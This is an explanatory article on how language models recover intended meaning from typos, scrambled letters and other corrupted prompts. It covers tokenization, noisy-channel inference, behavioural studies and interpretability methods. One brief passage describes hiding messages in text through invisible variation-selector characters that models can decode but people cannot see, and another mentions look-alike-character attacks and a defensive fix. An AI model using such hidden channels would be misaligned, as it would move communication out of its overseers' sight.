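# How Large Language Models Recover the Intended Input from Corrupted Prompts

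## Damaged prompts and the logic of guessing what was meant

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that take a piece of text, the prompt, and generate text in reply. Many prompts contain errors because people mistype, dictation software picks the wrong word, scanning software confuses similar letters, or other programs pass on text with pieces missing. Models often answer such prompts as if they contained no errors. For example, a present-day chatbot will normally answer "Waht is the captial of Frnace?" with "Paris", often without mentioning the misspellings.

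Relying on the familiar can also make a model answer an error-free question wrongly. A well-known riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, the dates add up and there is no riddle. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and 30 versions altered in this way, with extended reasoning switched off. On average, the models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but 50.7% of the altered ones, mostly because they kept giving trick answers when the plain answer was correct.

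Corruption here means any change that makes the text a model receives differ from the text its author intended. The intended input is the text or request the author meant to send. Recovery means answering as the intended input requires, even though the received text was corrupt. By these definitions, the question about France needs recovery. The question about the cowboy was not corrupt, so a model that brings the horse into its answer is correcting a prompt that had no error.

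### Kinds of corruption

The table shows the main kinds, with invented examples that all start from the same phrase.

| Kind | What changes | "a letter from my mother" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | The writer hits a wrong key, or drops, doubles or swaps letters | a letyer from my mother |
| Scrambled letters | Letters inside a word change places | a lteter from my mohter |
| Deletion | One or more words drop out | a from my mother |
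| Word substitution | A different real word takes the place of the right one | a letter to my mother |
| Speech-recognition error | A similar-sounding word appears | a ladder from my mother |
| Character-recognition error | Similar-looking characters change places | a letter frorn my mother |

Typos come from slips and fast typing, and the likely slips depend on the language's keyboard layout. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) accounts for this when simulating typos. Mishearings confuse phrases that sound alike, such as "thirty thousand pigs" and "thirty sows and pigs", an example from the course slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Rational inference in language*. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, add formatting debris, failed calls to other software, copy-and-paste noise and deliberate edits by attackers.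 They also tested prompts that kept every original word but had irrelevant sentences scattered through them. In their tests on five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, deleting words or replacing them with function words such as "the" did the most harm. Scrambling the spelling did less harm, and adding irrelevant sentences did the least.

These categories describe how an error arises, but the resulting text may fit a different one. Swapping two letters of "from" can give "form", a typo that results in a word substitution. A reader can tell that "frmo" is a mistake, but "form" could be what the author meant.

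Many Arabic words become different words if they lose a dot. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper by the developers of the Jais family of Arabic language models, reports that native speakers gave an earlier Jais model damaged questions. The model recovered the intended question almost every time, failing only when the damage produced another real word. For example, when one changed letter turned "fasting" (*al-siyām*) into "the hunter" (*al-sayyād*) in a question about the physical benefits of fasting, the model answered about the benefits of hunting.

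### Tokens, and what a typo does to them

An LLM works on tokens rather than directly on letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into these tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Each token has an identification number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) explains that developers build the vocabulary, the set of possible tokens, by running a learning algorithm over a large collection of text. In byte-pair encoding, a common choice, the algorithm repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words therefore end up as single tokens, while rarer words stay in pieces.

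A typo usually turns a common word into a rare string. The tokenizer studied in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) encodes "young" as one token but splits "youneg" into "you" and "neg". The model then gets two vectors whose usual meanings are unrelated to youth, instead of the vector for "young". The pieces may also be tokens that the model has rarely encountered. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), one extra letter in "assembly" leaves the fragment "sembly", which is rare in ordinary text. Splitting a misspelled word into more and rarer pieces than the correct word is called token fragmentation.

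How much a typo fragments a word depends on the vocabulary. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that "teh" may have its own token if it appears often enough in the text used to build the tokenizer. They compared fourteen models with the same architecture and data but different tokenizers. One tokenizer works on single bytes, with a vocabulary of only 259 entries, so it has no whole-word tokens to break. The models that used it or one other unconventional tokenizer were substantially more robust than those with standard subword tokenizers. Typing "form" for "from" causes no fragmentation in an ordinary English vocabulary, because one common token replaces another. A model can detect that mistake only from the neighbouring words.

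Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured disturbance by counting the edits needed to turn the original prompt's token sequence into the corrupted one. At equal rates of corruption, changing characters disturbed the sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping words. Part of that gap arises because a 10% rate means changing one character in ten but dropping one word in ten, and when one character in ten changes, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one wrong letter. The number of disturbed tokens also doesn't determine how much meaning is lost. When Tao and colleagues held token disturbance equal, removing a content word shifted a model's internal representation more than respelling one did.

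How a model handles the tokens depends on its training, most of which is next-word prediction. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token that did. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that this task continues to shape what models do after training, even on tasks that look nothing like prediction. The model learns which words tend to go together, so after "a letter" it gives "from" a much higher probability than "form". Internet text also contains many misspelled words followed by ordinary sentences, so to predict well after "Frnace", a model has to treat it much as it treats "France".

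### The noisy-channel formula

Psycholinguists worked out the logic of such guesses for human readers before LLMs existed. Their starting point was Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a message travels over a noisy channel and may arrive changed, as *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* recounts. Levy (2008), in *A noisy-channel model of rational human sentence comprehension under uncertain input*, objected that nearly all models of reading at the time assumed clean input, a perfectly formed and completely certain string of words. He applied Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to the case where the reader is unsure of the words themselves. In its simplest form the result is:

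P(intended | received) ∝ P(received | intended) × P(intended)

The left side is the posterior, the probability that the author meant a given text, given what the reader received. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get actual probabilities, one calculates the right side for every candidate and divides each result by their sum. P(intended) is the prior, how probable the candidate is before the reader sees the received text. P(received | intended) is the likelihood, how probable the received text would be if the author had meant that candidate. A good candidate has to be something an author would plausibly write and that could plausibly have turned into what arrived.

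Suppose the received text is "a letter form my mother". The writer may have meant "from" and swapped two letters, or may have meant "form", as in "I need a letter form my mother can fill in". The figures below are invented, and the priors take into account the words on either side of "form".

| Intended word | Prior in this context | Likelihood of receiving "form" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
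| from | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.000300 | about 0.75 |
| form | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.000099 | about 0.25 |

The priors do not add up to one because other words, such as "to", could fill the gap. The example ignores those words because they so rarely turn into "form". The letters alone favour "form" by a factor of 990, but the context favours "from" by a factor of 3,000, so "from" is about three times as likely.

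Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the outcome. If the typist makes this swap once in a hundred times, the posterior for "from" rises to 0.97. If the typist makes it once in ten thousand times, the posterior falls to 0.23, and the better guess is that the author meant "form", as written. A context clue is information elsewhere in the prompt that favours one reading of a damaged part, and it changes the prior. For example, if the words "can fill in" follow and raise the prior of "form" to 0.01, the posterior for "form" is 0.97, even with the prior of "from" left at 0.30.

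A reader who must choose one word in the original example should choose "from", because no other choice based on the same information is right more often. It is still wrong in a quarter of cases, when the author typed the right word and the reader replaced it. Making such a replacement without telling anyone is a silent correction. If the answer based on it also expresses no doubt about the input, that answer is a confident error. Giving only the word "from" omits the uncertainty expressed by the posterior of 0.75.

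Levy saw that the rule would sometimes override correct text, and used this to explain why people misread some grammatical sentences. After reading "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", many people say that the man hunted the deer. The grammar does not allow this reading because "the deer" is the subject of "ran". But adding "it" before "ran" would allow it, and a reader who allows for small errors will give some weight to the possibility that "it" was left out. In Levy's calculations, such misreadings were more common among the 100 most probable analyses of sentences like this one than when a comma after "hunted" ruled them out.

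Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, drew four predictions from the same reasoning and confirmed all of them with human readers. People lean towards a plausible meaning, especially when few edits separate it from the actual words. They treat missing and extra words differently, because accidentally losing a particular word is more likely than inserting one particular word out of a whole vocabulary. They repair more when they expect more noise, and less when odd meanings are common in the material. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review experiments in which listeners repaired sentences more readily when the speaker had a foreign accent, and in which readers who had seen many swapped words were quicker to suspect another swap. The likelihood therefore depends on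 who or what produced the text, and a model that receives only the text may have little information about its source.

### Why digits are different

Recovery depends on redundancy, the degree to which a reader can work out a lost piece of text from the rest. Ordinary prose has plenty of redundancy, but numbers often have almost none. Before the request "Please order 40 chairs" arrives, 30 or 50 chairs may be about as probable as 40, so the priors do not favour any of them. The likelihood favours whatever digit is in the text, so the formula returns 40 even when the writer meant 50 and hit the wrong key. If a scanner makes the first digit unreadable, there is no basis for choosing among the candidates. A number is recoverable only where something else determines it, such as a total at the foot of an invoice, or the pattern of a sequence like 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, the kind of material Garg and Beck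 used for part of their work.

Researchers who build robustness tests know this and avoid putting typos in such places. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) concerns turning operators' requests into formal service targets. It uses three rewrites of each of 716 requests. One rewrite was a hasty list, typically with three to five typos, but no typo changed a number, a unit or a service name. Reviewers for *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a French benchmark, failed any test item in which an edit had changed a numerical value or deleted the letters or words that express a negation. These rules are sensible for a test that needs one correct answer per item. But they mean that a high score shows robustness only to damage that leaves the meaning intact, while real typing errors also fall on digits and on the word "not".

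### Four outcomes

A model can respond to a possibly corrupted prompt in four ways. It can make a correct recovery, answering the question the author meant. It can make a wrong recovery, either answering a question that neither the received text nor the author's intention supports or "repairing" text that was right. It can give a literal reading, taking the received text as written. It can also ask for clarification.

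*Jais 3* gives an example of an ambiguous prompt. A user asks for a comparison of start-up growth in Riyadh with trends in "Duba". That may be Dubai with a letter missing, but Duba is also a city in Saudi Arabia.

| Reply | The author meant Dubai | The author meant Duba |
|---|---|---|
| Compares Riyadh with Dubai | Correct recovery | Wrong recovery |
| Compares Riyadh with Duba | Literal reading, wrong answer | Literal reading, right answer |
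| Asks which city | Request for clarification | Request for clarification |

"Duba" is also one letter away from "Cuba", and a reply about Cuba would be a wrong recovery in both columns. The same reply can succeed or fail depending on a fact the model cannot observe. A literal reading is a mistake for the question about fasting but correct for the cowboy who leaves on Monday. The Jais developers say they aim to answer the intended question when it is recoverable and to ask when it is not, but the model still has to tell the two situations apart, which is the hard part.

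Test accuracy counts both wrong recoveries and mistaken literal readings as errors, although correcting the first requires the model to rely more on the text as written and correcting the second requires it to rely on it less. Correct answers are ambiguous too. Garg and Beck count an input as repaired when the damaged version still produces the correct answer, but they caution that matching outputs do not show whether the model carried out the same computation it would have on the clean text. In a multiple-choice question, the damaged word may not have mattered, or the answer options may have given away the solution.

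### A description of the problem, not of the machinery

The formula defines the best guess for given priors and likelihoods, but it does not show how a person or a model arrives at that guess. Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025) make this distinction for human readers in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, where they treat noisy-channel theory as an account of the problem that comprehension solves and commit to as little as possible about the mental steps. The caution applies at least as strongly to LLMs. Next-word prediction does not require a model to list candidate words, estimate how often each one turns into the received string and multiply. A model might have learned only that text after "a letter form my mother" tends to continue like text after "a letter from my mother".

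Some LLM behaviour does fit the formula. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4, tested in 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, found that GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini favoured plausible readings of implausible sentences more strongly when they had to do arithmetic at the same time. Both results show a bias towards what is common or plausible. A prior would produce this bias, but so would a cruder preference for familiar text. Separating the two explanations takes experiments that vary the surviving letters and the context one at a time.

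## Reading damaged words: letters and context

Scrambling a word keeps all its letters but loses their order. It suits such experiments because researchers can control how much the spelling still reveals without changing the rest of the sentence. People can read scrambled text with some effort, especially if the first and last letters of each word stay in place. An internet meme made this effect, called typoglycemia, famous and attributed it to Cambridge University. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) reject that attribution but say laboratory studies support a weaker claim, that people can read words with rearranged letters, but less easily.

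### Scrambled sentences in 2023

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, built a test called Scrambled Bench with two tasks. In Scrambled Sentence Recovery, the model receives a scrambled sentence and must write out the original. In Scrambled Question Answering, it receives a multiple-choice question in clean text and a scrambled passage that contains the answer. They included the question-answering task because a model may understand a scrambled sentence but fail to follow the unusual instruction to restore it. The main set of sentences came from news quizzes published between March and August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorised.

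Cao and colleagues scrambled either all the letters of a word, all but the first, or all but the first and last. When scrambling all the letters, they also varied the share of words affected (20%, 50% or 100%). They left numerals unchanged. With every word fully scrambled, one sentence began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", which GPT-4 restored to "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters".

The score on the recovery task is the share of the damage that the model removes. It relies on edit distance, D, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another:

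recovery rate = [D(original, scrambled) − D(original, recovered)] / D(original, scrambled)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%. A negative score means the model's output was further from the original than the scrambled text was. Full scrambling put the average sentence about 135 edits away from the original, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 reduced that to about 5. The table gives the results for the five strongest models when the prompt contained no worked examples.

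| Model | Damage removed: first and last letters kept | Damage removed: first letter kept | Damage removed: all letters scrambled | Correct answers: clean passage | Correct answers: all letters scrambled | Correct answers: random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 96% | 96% | 98% | 93% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 86% | 78% | 97% | 82% | 53% |
| text-davinci-003 | 82% | 70% | 19% | 94% | 77% | 55% |
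| Falcon-180b | 83% | 58% | below 0 | 85% | 65% | 57% |
| Llama-2-70b | 71% | 42% | below 0 | 88% | 68% | 57% |

The models performed fairly similarly when the first and last letters stayed in place, but very differently when they did not. In a follow-up, Cao and colleagues scrambled the same words each time but varied which two letters stayed fixed. On the recovery task, models did best with the first and last letters fixed, next best with the first and a random one, then with the last and a random one, and worst with two random letters. The first letter therefore helps models more than the last, as it does human readers.

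The last column of the table shows how often models chose the right answer after random letters had replaced those of the passage. GPT-4 still got 62% right, using the question, the answer options, the numerals and its prior knowledge. Its 93% on scrambled passages therefore includes many questions that it could have answered without reading the passage. Cao and colleagues account for this when they report that GPT-4 kept 87.8% of its performance. They divide the accuracy gained from the scrambled passage by the accuracy gained from the original, (93.35 − 62.14) / (97.69 − 62.14). Simply dividing the scrambled accuracy by the original accuracy would give about 96%.

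Varying the share of scrambled words shows how much each model depended on intact neighbouring words. With three worked examples in the prompt, Falcon-180b removed 85% of the damage when one word in five was scrambled, 68% when half were, and 13% when all were. Longer stretches of damage also give a model more chances to lose its place in the text, but the size of the drop suggests that Falcon needed intact words around a damaged one. GPT-4 removed between 94% and 97% of the damage at every level, though it may have used context from words it had already restored. In a sentence about a baby-formula recall, it restored "rptsean" as "parents", although the letters alone could also spell "entraps" or "pastern".

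Part of this skill probably comes from errors in the training text. Cao and colleagues trained Llama-2-13b further on a simple-English Wikipedia in which they had scrambled 30% of the longer words in 60% of the samples. Its score on fully scrambled sentences rose from below zero to above that of Falcon-180b, which has almost fourteen times as many parameters. Training on a clean copy usually made little difference. Training on text with only neighbouring letters swapped, as in typing errors, helped about as much as training on fully scrambled words when the words in the test sentences kept their first and last letters. Direct access to the letters was not enough by itself. ByT5-xxl, which reads bytes and so receives every character separately, scored below zero on every version of the recovery task, though it may have failed to follow the instruction.

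### Why the letters usually suffice

If a reader ignores the order of a word's letters, "form" and "from" become the same word. Sperduti and Moreo counted such collisions in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts in which they counted 1,094,782 distinct words. When the first and last letters stay fixed, only 1,372 of these words, or about 0.12%, collide with another word. When all the letters can move, 13,904 collide, or 1.27%. For almost every word in the vocabulary, the letters identify the word even without their order, so the likelihood in the noisy-channel formula is enough to recover it without the prior.

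Those percentages count each distinct word once, however common it is. The colliding words include "from", "with", "who" and "there", so ambiguous words make up a much larger share of ordinary text than of the vocabulary. The corpus yielded 2.55 million test sentences for words that collide when their first and last letters stay fixed, and 36.2 million for words that collide under full scrambling.

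Sperduti and Moreo then tested whether context could separate the colliding words. They used BERT, an early language model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. In "I am originally [hidden word] New York", for example, they checked whether BERT gave "from" a higher score than "form". BERT ranked the right word first in 96.6% of the sentences with fixed end letters and in 97.0% of those with full scrambling. It never received the scrambled word. The list of candidates supplied the information that the letters would have given, and BERT used the context to choose among them.

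BERT did badly on a few pairs. It chose "spectre" over "sceptre" in only 39% of the sentences where "spectre" was right, and "premiss" over "impress" in 31%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so BERT favoured the wrong word in both cases. Across the whole test, word frequency had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.10 and 0.04). All the other words in these sentences were clean, so the 97% is an upper estimate of the same model's accuracy on fully scrambled text.

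A training experiment supports the idea that letter order carries little information. Sperduti and Moreo trained three small versions of BERT on Wikipedia, one on the ordinary text, one with the interior letters of every word sorted alphabetically, and one with all the letters sorted. Their average scores on GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, were 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694 respectively. With four times as much training, the model trained on sorted interiors reached 0.709, while the one trained on fully sorted words stayed at 0.694. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that sorting the interior letters hides information but destroys little of it, whereas sorting the whole word permanently loses some. However, alphabetical sorting respells a word the same way every time, so these models could learn the new spellings, while real errors are less regular.

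### Varying letters and context separately

In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) varied the letters and the context independently and examined the model's internal vectors instead of its answers. They took 7,556 samples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, each with one target word. They scrambled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the letters between the target word's first and last. At 50%, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". They also kept one of the same five percentages of the surrounding words and replaced the rest with underscores, which gave 25 combinations.

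An LLM revises the vector of each token in a series of steps called layers. The tokenizer usually splits a scrambled word into several pieces, and the vector of the last piece can draw on all the earlier ones. The semantic reconstruction score, or SemRecScore, compares that vector with the vector of the intact word at the same layer L:

SemRecScore(L) = (x_o · x_s) / (‖x_o‖ ‖x_s‖)

Here x_o is the vector of the original word and x_s is the vector of the last piece of the scrambled one. The score is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, which researchers interpret as unrelated. To check the score, Wang and colleagues compared lighter and heavier scramblings of the same word. When the difference in scrambling was large, the version with the lower score almost always disturbed the model's next-word predictions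 more.

Spelling had a large effect on the score in the three main Llama models, which had 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. The score rose to nearly 1 by the final layer when a quarter of the interior letters were scrambled, but only to about 0.5 when all of them were. Context had almost no effect, and the curves for different amounts of it nearly coincided, apart from a slight drop when every surrounding word was removed. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the curves coincided even for the most heavily scrambled words. Wang and colleagues therefore call word form the core factor, and they found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and two Qwen2.5 models.

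The noisy-channel formula predicts both this result and BERT's success with context alone, because the two experiments used very different words. Wang and colleagues chose targets of at least ten letters that form a single token when spelled correctly, and they always kept the first and last letters in place. Hardly any English word other than "relationship" could turn into "relatinioshp", so context isn't needed to identify it. Sperduti and Moreo tested only words for which the letters leave at least two candidates, so choosing between them requires context.

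The measurements differ too. Llama models process text from left to right, so the vector at the end of a scrambled word can reflect only that word and the text before it. In "a letter form my mother", the most helpful words, "my mother", come after "form". BERT could use the words on both sides, and a model in Cao and colleagues' recovery task had the whole sentence before producing any output. SemRecScore also measures similarity between vectors, not whether the model would produce the right word if asked.

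These differences do not explain everything. A score of 0.5 for words with fully scrambled interiors left plenty of room for improvement, yet the preceding words did not help. Wang and colleagues contrast this with human readers, who rely more on context as the spelling gets worse. Their result is good evidence that the early repair of a long word depends on its letters, but weaker evidence that models make little use of context by the time they answer.

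*Close or Cloze?* (Moffett and Dhingra, 2025) tested this more directly by asking for the damaged word itself, both alone and in a sentence. It used nine methods of altering words, which imitated sounds, made typing errors or substituted look-alike characters. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 matched or beat people at recovering the words. Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon models did worse than people, particularly with look-alike characters. Among these open models, those that were better at recovering isolated words were also better at recovering words in context. This fits the idea that using context builds on the ability to decode letters, although a generally stronger model would tend to do better at both. Moffett and Dhingra also trained a small ByT5 model to restore words containing look-alike characters before another model read them, which reduced the damage from such attacks.

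Some alterations are invisible, so human readers cannot reliably judge how damaged such a prompt is. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) describes a proposal to hide information in text by inserting invisible characters called variation selectors. A person sees a normal sentence while the model receives one full of extra characters, and models that have the encoding scheme can decode part of the hidden message.

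### A missing "to" and an extra "to"

A sentence can contain an error even when every word is spelled correctly. "The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle received the daughter, but adding "to" before "the daughter" makes the sentence sensible. "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" has the same odd meaning, but fixing it with a single edit requires assuming that the writer inserted "to" by mistake. People repair the sentence with the missing "to" more often, as the noisy-channel account predicts.

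In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), Cai, Duan and colleagues gave this test to the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT and to Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They used 20 sentences, each in plausible and implausible forms, and ran the experiment 1,000 times. They followed each sentence with a question such as "Did the daughter receive something/someone?" For the implausible sentences about the candle, "yes" means that the model has chosen the sensible reading over the literal one.

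ChatGPT abandoned the literal reading for 92% of the implausible sentences with a missing "to" and 56% of those with an extra "to", but for only 3% of the plausible sentences. A simple preference for plausible meanings cannot easily explain the gap between 92% and 56%, because both versions have the same literal meaning and the same sensible alternative. The gap suggests that ChatGPT was sensitive to how easily each error could arise, which the likelihood represents in the formula. The pattern remained when Cai and colleagues left out the example sentences that ChatGPT might have been trained on through published papers.

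Vicuna's figures were 54% and 47%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It also gave nonliteral answers to 37% of the plausible sentences, so it performed poorly on the task itself, and its answers provide little evidence of how it handles errors.

In other experiments in the same work, ChatGPT often missed mistakes that a dropped word could not explain. Cai and colleagues asked it trivia questions containing a wrong word, such as one that called the cartoon dog Snoopy a cat or a mouse, and told it to reply "wrong" if it noticed an error. In January 2023, ChatGPT replied "wrong" to 13% of the questions where the wrong word was close in meaning to the right one and 17% of those where the meaning was more distant. A model can therefore be sensitive to likely slips and still tend to miss other words that do not fit.

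ChatGPT and Vicuna responded to a clue about the writer but showed no clear response to one in the story. People are more likely to take "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with a rifle" to mean that the poacher had the rifle if they have just read about two poachers rather than one, because that reading tells them which poacher died. ChatGPT chose it 6% of the time in both cases. The word "dangerous" may already have identified the poacher, but Vicuna showed no clear effect either, at 36% and 37%, when Cai and colleagues removed the word. The clue about the writer was whether the user claimed to be American or British, which affected how the models interpreted words like "bonnet", a hat in American English and part of a car in British English. ChatGPT produced the American meaning 46% of the time for a user who claimed to be American and 36% for one who claimed to be British, while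 Vicuna did so 62% and 33% of the time.

### Reading while doing arithmetic

People rely more on plausibility when they are busy with something else. Emura and Sugawara tested whether the same holds for models by inserting arithmetic problems into sentences, with one symbol or number between each pair of words. A typical item begins "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender x5633". In the dual task, the model had to solve the arithmetic and then answer a question such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" In the noisy single task, it received the same text but could ignore the arithmetic, and in the single task it received only the sentence. Comparing the dual task with the noisy single task separates the effect of calculating from the effect of the inserted symbols and numbers.

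The sums used numbers of one to 30 digits, and each sentence contained two further clauses to keep track of. Emura and Sugawara kept only the trials in which the model solved the sums correctly, so that a model could not reduce its workload by skipping them. For each item, they calculated the difference in accuracy between the plausible and implausible versions and tested whether this difference grew when the model had to do the sums.

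GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini each did significantly worse on implausible sentences in the dual task in four of the six grammatical constructions that remained in the analysis. The drops were small for o3-mini and o4-mini, whose accuracy stayed near 100% in every condition. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally fell as soon as the sums appeared in the text, and having to solve them made no clear further difference. The sums may have made the words harder for these four models to connect, or the obvious noise may have led them to rely less on the literal reading, as a noisy-channel reader would.

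Emura and Sugawara also gave the easiest version of the task to 33 people and kept the results of the 14 who passed the same accuracy checks as the models. Their accuracy on implausible sentences fell from 92% in the single task to 75% in the dual task. They were less accurate on implausible sentences than on plausible ones by 2.5 percentage points in the single task, 3.5 in the noisy task and 6.4 in the dual task. These differences are in the same direction as those of GPT-4o and the two smaller models, but the group was too small for a statistical test.

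When a model gives an implausible sentence a sensible reading, Emura and Sugawara score this as an error, while Cai and colleagues treat it as a humanlike repair. Neither approach is right for every user. Someone who types "the cocktail blended the bartender" has probably made a mistake, unless the sentence comes from a cartoon script or a grammar exercise.

The errors under load also cast doubt on a purely noisy-channel explanation. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini were most likely to misread sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift". The simplest repair here is to remove an extra "to", which ChatGPT in 2022 was less willing to do than to add a missing one. But without the small grammatical words, the sentence becomes "chef sent friend gift", which is the order of an ordinary sentence. Emura and Sugawara conclude that under load these models pay less attention to words like "to"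 and "by" and rely on general knowledge and the order of the main words, which is a cruder strategy than weighing how likely each slip is.

They could not compare the two kinds of slip directly because they had to drop the double-object sentences, the type missing "to". Accuracy on those sentences was below 80% even without any arithmetic. If the implausible versions caused the low scores, GPT-4o and the newer models were still repairing the missing "to" as ChatGPT had in 2022, even without the extra load of arithmetic.

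## How a model restores meaning layer by layer

A model's answers show whether it recovered the intended input, but not how. To learn how, researchers record or alter the vectors inside the network while it processes damaged text. Researchers outside the companies that build LLMs can do this only with models whose internals are public, so most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading chatbots.

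### Parts of the network and ways to study them

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers. Each layer of a transformer updates a token's vector, called its hidden state, by adding another vector to it. The running total that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately using many units called neurons, each of which outputs one number, its activation. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to give every possible next token a score, or logit, which it converts into a probability.

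Some methods only read these internal values, while others change them and run the model again.

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Train a simple classifier to predict something from a hidden state | The hidden state contains the information, though the model may not use it |
| Similarity measurement | Compare the hidden states for clean and damaged text | The damage changed the hidden state by a certain amount |
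| Ablation | Switch off some neurons or heads | The model's answer depended on them |
| Activation patching | Copy internal values from a run on one text into a run on another | The copied values affect the answer |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes patching as overwriting activations with stored ones from a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and researchers replace one hidden state with the corresponding one from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model then answers "Paris", the copied state was enough to change the answer in that prompt. To study recovery, researchers copy activations from a run on the clean text into a run on the damaged text.

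Probes and similarity measurements provide correlational evidence. Ablation and patching provide causal evidence but can still mislead. Switching off a neuron may harm abilities unrelated to typos, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows mathematically that patching one place at a time can miss effects that depend on two places together.

### Putting the pieces of a word together

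A model has to combine the tokens "you" and "neg" to recover "young". It often has to combine tokens for correctly spelled words too, because many have no token of their own. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) calls this process detokenization and studies it with words such as "table" that can be one token or two.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split single-token words into two to five pieces and translated the hidden states at each layer back into tokens. For 93.2% of the words, the original appeared in at least one layer. This shows that the original word can usually be recovered from the hidden states, but not that the model needs that information.

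In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recover the original tokens of text that has been split into characters. They gave three models multiple-choice questions in which every character was a separate token. At each layer, they compared the hidden states with the model's vectors for whole tokens, and counted an original token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position. The best layer recovered between 51% and 97% of the tokens, depending on the model and the question set.

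They then altered the hidden states of each word's characters by subtracting the component that pointed towards the whole word, in every layer from a chosen one to the last. Accuracy fell substantially when they started in an early layer but hardly changed when they started in a late one. In another experiment, they stopped the characters of a word from attending to one another. Doing this in the first five layers reduced the number of recovered words, and doing it from an early layer onwards reduced accuracy. Both results are causal evidence that models use the rebuilt words. However, starting early also affects more layers, which may account for part of the difference.

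Recovering more words did not always mean better answers. On a set of easy science questions, Yang and colleagues obtained these results:

| Model | Tokens recovered at the best layer | Accuracy lost when every character was a separate token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 97% | 3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 35.8 points |

Llama may have done poorly partly because it recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers. Removing those tokens did great harm, while removing the many it recovered later had little effect. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recovered more words early and lost less accuracy.

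All the letters in these questions were correct and in the right order. With "youneg", the model must also overcome the effect of a wrong letter.

### Neurons that respond to typos

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, the source of the "youneg" example, Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the wrong letter and not just to the split. They gave ten Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). For each model, they chose 1,000 or 5,000 definitions that it answered correctly and with high confidence. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the words that mattered most to the answer. With one typo, accuracy fell from 100% to between 69% for the smallest Llama and 96% for the largest Qwen.

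Their control was a version with correct spelling but the same number of tokens as the typo version. For "a / you / neg / swan", it could be "a / y / oung / swan". They scored each neuron n as follows:

Δ(n) = s(n, typo) − max[s(n, clean), s(n, split)]

Here, s is the neuron's average activation at the selected words and at the position just before the answer. A neuron gets a high score only if it is more active for the typo than for either the intact word or the correctly spelled pieces. Tsuji and colleagues call the top-scoring 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons".

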